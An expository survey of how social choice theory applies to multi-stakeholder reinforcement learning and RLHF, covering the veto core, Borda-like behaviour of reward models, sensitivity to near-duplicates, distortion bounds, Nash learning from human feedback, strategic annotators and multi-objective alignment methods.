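*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) defines the veto core relative to any probability distribution over the alternatives. The distribution determines how much influence each coalition has. In the paper's example of a uniform distribution failing, the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1, and of 100 voters, 99 like only 0 and one likes only 1. Only 0 and 1 matter, but the uniform distribution gives single points zero probability, so the voters could end up vetoing both.

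One option they discuss is to scale each person's utilities to add up to 1, then give more weight to alternatives with more utility. If an alternative has over half of the total utility and clearly more than half of the voters rank it first, it is then the only member of the core. But this weighting requires the cardinal utilities that volume ranks were supposed to avoid.

Counting duplicates is sometimes justified. Chooi and colleagues imagine a language model that usually writes neutral summaries of a debate but insults a minority 1% of the time. A rule that treats the neutral summaries as one alternative could select the insult if a slight majority prefers it. The veto core lets a small minority of voters block the insult, because insults are rare in the distribution. This argument works if frequency reflects how mainstream an alternative is, but the number of names for an action does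 not reflect this.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) calls a learning method robust to approximate clones if adding near-copies of an alternative barely changes the result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that weights each alternative by the share of the space that lies closest to it. A designer could apply the same idea to policies by measuring distance between their effects rather than their actions. Halpern and colleagues point out that someone then has to decide when two alternatives count as close.

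Chooi and colleagues also provide an algorithm that needs no volumes. It draws alternatives at random, then repeatedly picks a random voter and removes that voter's least favourite, until one alternative is left. The number of draws depends on the precision required but not on the number of voters. They tested this approach on 100 political statements, using a language model to simulate 100 voters. They gave the rules only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. A veto rule almost always picked a statement in the core for all 100 voters, which it was designed to do. Among the standard rules, Borda came closest on all six topics, and plurality did worse than picking a statement at random.

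The random draws would be a problem for policies, because most points in a large polytope are aimless policies and the algorithm can only return one it has drawn. The algorithm would work better with a set of trained policies, although whoever trained them would control the agenda.

### What ranks leave out

The large number of aimless policies also distorts the ranks. Suppose that the agent divides its time equally between 100 states, each with two actions, and that someone gets a point whenever it takes the first action. A random policy takes that action about 50% of the time, with little variation because this is an average over 100 states. So a policy that takes it 60% of the time beats over 99.9% of all policies, and one that takes it 40% of the time beats fewer than 0.1%. If everyone's rewards are like this, Borda roughly counts the people who get more than half of their maximum, and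 it hardly distinguishes between getting 60% and 100% of it.

Like variance voting, volume ranks violate Arrow's independence condition, because the comparison of two policies depends on the rest of the polytope. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2025) argues that Arrow's condition is too strict, since it prevents a rule from considering how strong people's preferences are. Under his weaker condition, as Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) explains it, a third alternative may affect the ranking of x and y only by moving into or out of the space between them on someone's ballot. Maskin proves that only the Borda count satisfies both this condition and several widely accepted axioms.

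When preferences are measured by volume, the strength of someone's preference between two policies is the share of the polytope that lies between them. This measure is defensible if the alternatives are spread over the whole range from bad to good, but poor when almost all of them are in the middle, as in the example with 100 states.

Ranks also can't show that one person has more at stake than another. Suppose the agent can only keep the reservoir high, which floods one resident's house, or low, which spoils another's boating. Max-quantile then floods the house half of the time. Alamdari and colleagues have a good reason to ignore the scales of rewards when an agent learns those rewards from behaviour, because behaviour doesn't reveal the scales. But the town could find out what the flood damage costs, and a rule based on ranks can't use that information.

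Other recent work keeps some of it. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a method that learns each stakeholder's weights on several criteria, scales each set of weights to length 1 and averages them. The researchers note that this requires a common normalisation, and the choice of normalisation affects the result. If one person cares only about the first of two criteria and another cares about both equally, the average puts 71% of the weight on the first criterion. If each person's weights instead add up to 1, the figure is 75%.

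*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) treats writing a joint statement as a MOMDP in which each action adds a word or part of a word. Each person's utility for a statement is the probability that a language model representing them would write it. Blair and Larson choose the lottery over statements that maximises Nash welfare. Such a lottery is always in the ex-ante core, meaning no group could do better by controlling its proportional share of the probability. In the ten-hour day, each client alone could use half the probability to secure five expected hours, so only the coin flip is in this core. Like Nash welfare, the ex-ante core needs a meaningful zero for each person's utility but no common unit.

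Their method has to list every possible statement, and the number of statements grows exponentially with length, which was the original obstacle. The test of the core used statements of only four tokens, with three choices per token. In that test, no coalition could improve on the Nash lottery, but coalitions could improve on a uniform lottery and on the utilitarian choice.

*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) defines a core over people's shares in the decision rather than their rewards, on the view that representation is valuable in itself. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends Moulin's veto core to elections with several winners, which could help a group agree on a short list of policies.

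### Voting on one action at a time

An agent can avoid the space of policies altogether by holding a vote whenever it has to act. Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, simulate a traffic light at the crossing of two one-way roads. Every five seconds, the approaching drivers vote for one of two objectives, fewer stops or shorter waits, to apply to all traffic. The agent has a separately trained Q-network for each objective, and it chooses an action as follows:

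1. Each network estimates the future return Q of letting either road go.
2. A softmax function turns each network's estimates into positive numbers that add up to 1, by dividing e^Q for each action by the total.
3. The agent weights these numbers by the votes, adds them up and takes the action with the higher score.

Under proportional voting, the weights are the objectives' shares of the vote. Under majority voting, the winning objective gets all the weight.

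Used alone, the network for reducing stops learned never to change the light, so cars on one road waited forever. The network for reducing waits changed it constantly, which caused many stops. In simulations where half of the drivers preferred each objective, both voting schemes balanced the two. Proportional voting did better than majority voting at four of the six traffic levels. In light traffic, it did worse than a network trained on the product of the two objectives, but in heavy traffic it did better than the networks trained on fixed combinations of them.

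The main advantage is that drivers who have waited a long time can change their votes, and the operator can add an objective by training one more network. In the simulation, however, drivers never changed their votes, so the results vary only with who was at the junction. Drivers also had only two options, so they had no reason to vote dishonestly, as they would with three.

The softmax function doesn't make the objectives comparable. Estimates of −1 and −2 become 0.73 and 0.27, but in units a tenth of the size they would be −10 and −20, which become almost 1 and 0. The objective with the smaller units therefore has more influence. Each network also makes its estimates as if its objective will win every later vote, an error that Ecoffet and Lehman's learning rule prevents.

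Proportional weights don't guarantee proportional results either. If 60% of drivers always want fewer stops, and the two networks favour opposite actions equally strongly, the majority wins every vote. The veto core would divide the time between the two sides, but the agent would have to compute a new policy whenever the mix of drivers changed.

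## Does training on human feedback already act as a voting rule?

Nobody has yet tried voting on whole policies outside small environments, but developers of language models already combine many people's preferences when they train on human feedback. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one.
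2. An algorithm fits a reward to everyone's answers together, usually with the Bradley–Terry model.
3. The developer trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

None of these steps includes an explicit rule for combining the preferences of annotators who disagree, but the fitted reward combines them anyway.

### The Borda result

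*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a reward model trained on human comparisons can act as a voting rule by ranking responses by Borda score, which here means the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative. This result assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any number.

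The June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues traces the key equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and gives a short proof. At the best fit, no small change to any one reward improves the fit, which requires each response's average predicted win rate to equal its average actual win rate. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate, so rewards and Borda scores rank the responses in the same order.

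Suppose a chatbot can give a blunt answer to a contested question, give a balanced one, or refuse to answer. 60% of annotators rank the blunt answer first, the balanced one second and refusal last. The other 40% rank the balanced answer first, refusal second and the blunt answer last.

| Response | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to balanced | Preferred to refusal | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
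| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | 0 |

Only differences between rewards matter, so the refusal's reward is set to 0. The balanced answer gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers the blunt answer to either alternative. The fitted rewards imply that only 42% of annotators prefer blunt to balanced, but 60% do. The model assigns one reward to each response, so it can't match all of these three comparisons.

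Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. Critics say it favours bland ones. Some developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, which changes the rule to Copeland's. Copeland's rule ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, so it would choose the blunt answer. *Differential Voting* (2026) therefore treats the choice of training loss as a normative decision, and designs losses that correspond to different voting rules.

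The last step of RLHF can exaggerate small differences in reward. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to

original probability × e^(β × reward)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty for changing. If the three answers were equally likely before training, β = 1 gives balanced 51%, blunt 38% and refusal 11%. With β = 10, the model gives the balanced answer over 95% of the time. Researchers call this narrowing preference collapse.

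### Near-duplicates

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses annotators compare it with. Suppose the chatbot produces four versions of the balanced answer instead of one. Each version still beats the refusal every time, but only ties with the other versions, so its score falls to 0.58. The blunt answer stays at 0.60 and now wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. This problem is realistic because language models often write the same answer in slightly different ways.

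*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proves that the standard fit is sensitive to near-duplicates, and that weighting each response by its share of the space of responses fixes this. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. If the blunt, balanced and refusing answers represent equal shares of the possible responses, the four paraphrases together count as much as the blunt answer, and the balanced answer wins again. The guarantee assumes that annotators' preferences change gradually as a response changes. In a test on answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators, adding near-duplicates changed the standard reward significantly more than the weighted one.

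### When all annotators agree

If every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher Borda score, so an unrestricted reward never contradicts a unanimous preference. But a real reward model calculates rewards from features of the text, so changing the reward of one response also changes the rewards of others. Halpern and colleagues report a 2024 proof by Luise Ge and colleagues that a reward linear in fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide range of other loss functions.

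Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that has only one annotator. In one version of it, each response has two features, which the annotator weights at 0.2 and 1. The fitted weights can be any two numbers whose squares add up to 1.

| Response | Features | Annotator's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
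| a | (1, 0) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.08 | −0.09 |

The fitted weights are about 1.00 and 0.05, so the reward ranks b above c, the opposite of what the annotator prefers. Response a differs greatly from b and c, mainly in the first feature, so putting nearly all the weight there improves the fit most. Responses b and c differ so little that ranking them correctly hardly improves the fit. With several annotators, the weights stay small without an explicit limit, because when annotators disagree about a pair, a large difference in reward fits some of their answers very badly.

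Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem persists for more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and, given suitable limits on the network's parameters, neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree d has d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or eight for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. This is consistent with the Borda result, since a sufficiently flexible model can fit any given set of responses. The proof doesn't establish how often large reward models make this mistake in practice.

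They suggest changing the data instead. If the differences between compared responses all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions, a linear reward respects unanimous preferences under suitable assumptions. It can still contradict the majority, even when the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking. Real comparisons are not spread this evenly, so developers would have to select or reweight them.

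Large groups of annotators rarely agree completely, so these results have limited practical importance for ordinary RLHF. Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind a different use, where the voters are a few principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Complete agreement is then common, and a reversal means the model gets a higher reward for a response that is worse on every principle.

### What comparisons leave out

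A comparison shows which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant then benefits users by 1.2 units on average, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out.

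Labels do contain some information about how strongly people prefer one response, because in the Bradley–Terry model people choose more consistently when the difference matters more to them. But pooling everyone's labels destroys much of this information. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proves that no algorithm can reliably recover the average reward of even two annotators from their pooled labels, however many labels it has. Suppose 75% of the labels favour one response over another. Both annotators may choose it 75% of the time, which implies an average difference in reward of 1.1. Or one may choose it 50.1% of the time and the other 99.9%, which implies an average difference of about 3.5.

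Social choice theorists measure the possible loss as distortion, the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a rule actually achieves, in the worst case. This assumes that everyone's utility is on a common scale, here from 0 to 1. Both rows below are compatible with the annotators' rankings of the chatbot's three answers:

| Majority's utilities for blunt, balanced, refusal | Minority's utilities | Average for blunt | Average for balanced |
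|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

Borda chooses the balanced answer in both cases. That answer is best in the first case, but achieves only 30% of the highest possible average in the second.

Halpern and colleagues report bounds that Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang proved in 2025. The bounds apply when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with precision η, so that a response whose utility is higher by g is e^(ηg) times as likely to win as to lose. Without the penalty for changing the model, the distortion of RLHF is at least about η when η is large, and at most proportional to η². Distortion can grow with precision because very precise annotators choose the better response almost every time, even if the difference in utility is small, so their labels carry less information about the size of that difference.

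If each annotator makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, and an egalitarian designer needs to tell these apart. Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences under fairly mild conditions. The time someone takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

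### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy whose responses annotators would prefer at least half of the time against those of any other policy, without assigning a reward to each response. In practice, the policy trains against opponents based on its own earlier versions. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with a single prompt and no penalty for changing the policy, the result is the same as that of maximal lotteries, a voting rule from the 1960s to 1980s that can choose a lottery over alternatives instead of a single winner.

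If three responses form a Condorcet cycle with equal majorities, the maximal lottery gives each a probability of 1/3. If one response beats all the others, the lottery always chooses it. In the chatbot example, it therefore always chooses the blunt answer, which 40% of annotators rank last. Whenever the annotators form two groups, each with a single shared ranking, the lottery chooses the larger group's favourite.

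Gölz and colleagues nevertheless prove that maximal lotteries have a distortion of at most about η/2 when η is large, and that no other method can guarantee less from pooled comparisons with one comparison per annotator. A version of this guarantee holds even when training penalizes changes to the model. But the guarantee only limits how far average utility can fall below the best possible average, so it doesn't protect minorities. With the first row of utilities above, the blunt answer achieves 64% of the best possible average and leaves the minority with nothing.

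Near-copies of a response can affect a maximal lottery no matter how similar they are to the original, although exact copies don't. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists Nash learning among the methods that make the aggregation rule more explicit. It describes some of the connections between such methods and social choice as not yet settled practice.

### Strategic annotators

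Annotators who know how RLHF works can influence the result by misreporting their preferences. In the chatbot example, suppose that everyone in the majority claims to prefer the refusal to the balanced answer. The balanced answer's Borda score then falls from 0.70 to 0.40, and the blunt answer wins with 0.60. The blunt answer would still win if only slightly more than a third of the majority misreported.

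By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, nearly every voting rule can be manipulated in some situations. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this includes rules that neural networks learn. Training may make manipulation harder or rarer, but it can't eliminate manipulation.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study methods that estimate a separate linear reward for each annotator and then combine the rewards. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by answering falsely. They show that two existing methods are not strategyproof. The first maximises the sum of the annotators' rewards, and the second maximises the lowest reward. In the worst case, a single annotator can reduce average welfare under the first method from nearly the maximum to nearly zero by claiming to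 care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

Strategyproof methods can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, or 10% with ten annotators. Such a method must either always follow the same annotator or always choose between the same two options, and either can be very bad for almost everyone.

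They compromise by taking the median of the annotators' estimated weights for each feature. As with the median value system, exaggeration does not change the result. The algorithm then chooses a policy that does well even under the least favourable estimates that fit the data. Annotators can gain less by lying as the number of comparisons grows, and welfare approaches the optimum as both comparisons and annotators increase. The proof assumes that a policy can set each feature's average independently of the others. This is a strong assumption for language, since more detailed answers are usually longer.

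*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable result for ordinary RLHF. It describes a model by its impact, a vector averaged over all choices between two responses y and y′. Each choice contributes the difference between the responses' features multiplied by (p − ½), where p is the model's probability of choosing y. If people's utilities are linear in the features, each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the impact vector's components. The possible impacts form a polytope, like the occupancy measures in the policy-voting method.

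RLHF provably has the same effect as answering each question by picking a random annotator and following that person's choice. If annotators choose without error, this rule is strategyproof. When every annotator labels the same mix of questions, the rule is a random dictatorship, in which each person has a fixed chance of deciding.

This is consistent with the examples of successful lying. Pooled labels give each annotator one vote per comparison, so annotators can't claim to care intensely about a feature, as they can when a method estimates each person's rewards separately. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that the model chooses between two given responses with the probabilities it has learned, and that its users ask the same mix of questions as the annotators saw. In the chatbot example, the lie works because the model is instead trained to write the response with the highest reward.

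Random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. This did not happen in tests on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, where the strategyproof method lost only a limited share of welfare. In the language model data, however, RLHF left some of the 2,387 annotators worse off than random choices would have.

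Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore also maximise total welfare subject to a minimum for each person. They prove that this is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below their minimum. The minimums protected those annotators but lowered the average somewhat, and a small number of people accounted for most of that reduction. These totals depend on comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which is questionable because someone who answers more consistently appears to have stronger preferences in a Bradley–Terry fit. Careful annotators therefore count for more unless the fits are rescaled.

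### Keeping the rewards separate

Pooling also hides disagreement from developers. Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by training a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. A wide range suggests that annotators disagreed or judged by different criteria. On a dataset that mixes comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, the model detected responses on which the two criteria conflict. Many "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests, exploit this conflict. The reward model preferred the harmful answer significantly less often when it scored responses with wide ranges more cautiously.

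Multi-objective RLHF uses a separate reward for each quality or group from the start. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) relate MORL to pluralistic alignment, which tries to accommodate people's different values. The components of the reward can represent values or stakeholders.

They also propose doing both at once. The reward vector v measures values, each stakeholder i has a utility function uᵢ over those values, and the agent maximises

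W(u₁(v), …, uₙ(v))

where W is a welfare function. This separates how much people care about each value from how the agent should treat people who disagree. As of 2024, Vamplew and colleagues knew of no agent that worked this way.

One obstacle is the number of objectives. Most MORL research uses two to four, but a well-known psychological theory of basic values has ten, and an agent with one component per stakeholder might need thousands. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) keeps the number small by learning a few reward components that all annotators share and a set of weights for each annotator. A new annotator then needs to make only a few comparisons. Grouping people by value system also keeps the number small, but this method lets each person have their own weights.

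Suitable data is also scarce. Vamplew and colleagues recommend the PRISM dataset, which records who gave each rating, how they rated responses on qualities such as factuality and safety, and how much they said each quality mattered to them. However, its content is entirely in English, and its participants were online workers.

### Several objectives and several groups

*Projection Optimization* comes close to the combined approach. Each group of users has its own weights on the objectives and its own p-mean for combining them, and is satisfied when its p-mean reaches a chosen level. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

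1. Train a separate language model for each objective.
2. Combine these models using the current weights, and estimate the average reward on each objective.
3. Find the nearest set of average rewards that would satisfy the groups, and shift the weights towards the objectives that fall short.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

To combine the models, the algorithm raises each model's probability for the next word to the power of that model's weight and multiplies the results. This requires no further training, even if a group changes its p-mean. For several groups, the algorithm can either aim to satisfy all of them or minimise a weighted measure of how far each group is from being satisfied.

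The researchers tested this on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. With one group and p = 0.5, the method came closest to the target for all five sets of weights on harmlessness and helpfulness. At equal weights, it missed by 0.015, compared with 0.078 and 0.103 for two linear methods. With harmlessness and humour, it came closest in four of five cases, but two of those margins were 0.003 or less. The linear methods were not designed to reach these targets, which gives the new method an advantage in the comparison.

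For two groups, the researchers compared it with a method that maximises the lowest of several scores. One group's target used a p-mean with p = 0.5, and the other required both average rewards to be at least 1. The results for harmlessness and humour were mixed (lower is better):

| Weight on harmlessness (the rest is on humour) | Distance from target, projection method | Distance from target, lowest-score method |
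|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 70% | 0.62 | 1.34 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 0.21 |

The method did better with harmlessness and helpfulness, winning in four of five cases. But the groups did not conflict in that test, because the second group required only that neither average reward be negative, which the first group's target already guaranteed.

When the aim was to maximise the lower of two average rewards, the projection method did better for harmlessness and helpfulness. It did worse for harmlessness and humour, where the lower average was 1.097 against 1.146, although the paper describes its performance as better.

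All of these targets apply to averages over many prompts, as under SER. A chatbot could meet a target for harmlessness while giving some very harmful answers, as long as its other answers raised the average enough. The p-means also need a meaningful zero, which comparisons can't supply, so the theory assumes that a known baseline policy has a known average reward.

In the chatbot example, the developer could see from separate rewards for the two groups that 40% of annotators rank the blunt answer last. If the rewards also measured utility on a common scale, the developer could tell the two rows of utilities apart. Maximising the average would then favour the balanced answer in the first row and the blunt answer in the second, while maximising the lowest utility would favour the balanced answer in both. The developer can't apply either rule reliably with one pooled reward. But even with separate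 rewards, the developer would still have to decide which rule to use, which groups should have a reward, and how to compare their scales.

### Should social choice guide alignment?

An and Du describe two positions on how far alignment researchers should rely on social choice theory. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that it should guide the use of human feedback, because people will keep disagreeing and developers need a principled way to combine their views. Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig, also in 2024, warned against applying social choice theorems directly. In RLHF, the collection of feedback can be strategic, the policy keeps changing, and users ask questions unlike those the annotators saw. Dai and Fleisig still consider social choice theory's criteria for good voting rules useful for analysing RLHF.

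The proofs about reward models partly support both sides. Voting theory correctly predicted a problem in RLHF from Borda's known weakness with near-duplicates, and it also suggested a repair. But a reward model that has to generalise from features can reverse a unanimous preference, which Borda never does. Halpern and colleagues add that even a reward with good properties may not lead to a policy that has them, so researchers also have to check the final model's behaviour.

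A voting rule also can't correct for who gets to vote. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that if the annotators are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the trained model doesn't reflect society's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues make a similar point about RLHF, where the make-up of the annotator pool already determines each group's influence. Reweighting the annotators can correct a known imbalance between groups, but it can't supply the preferences of a group that has no annotators.
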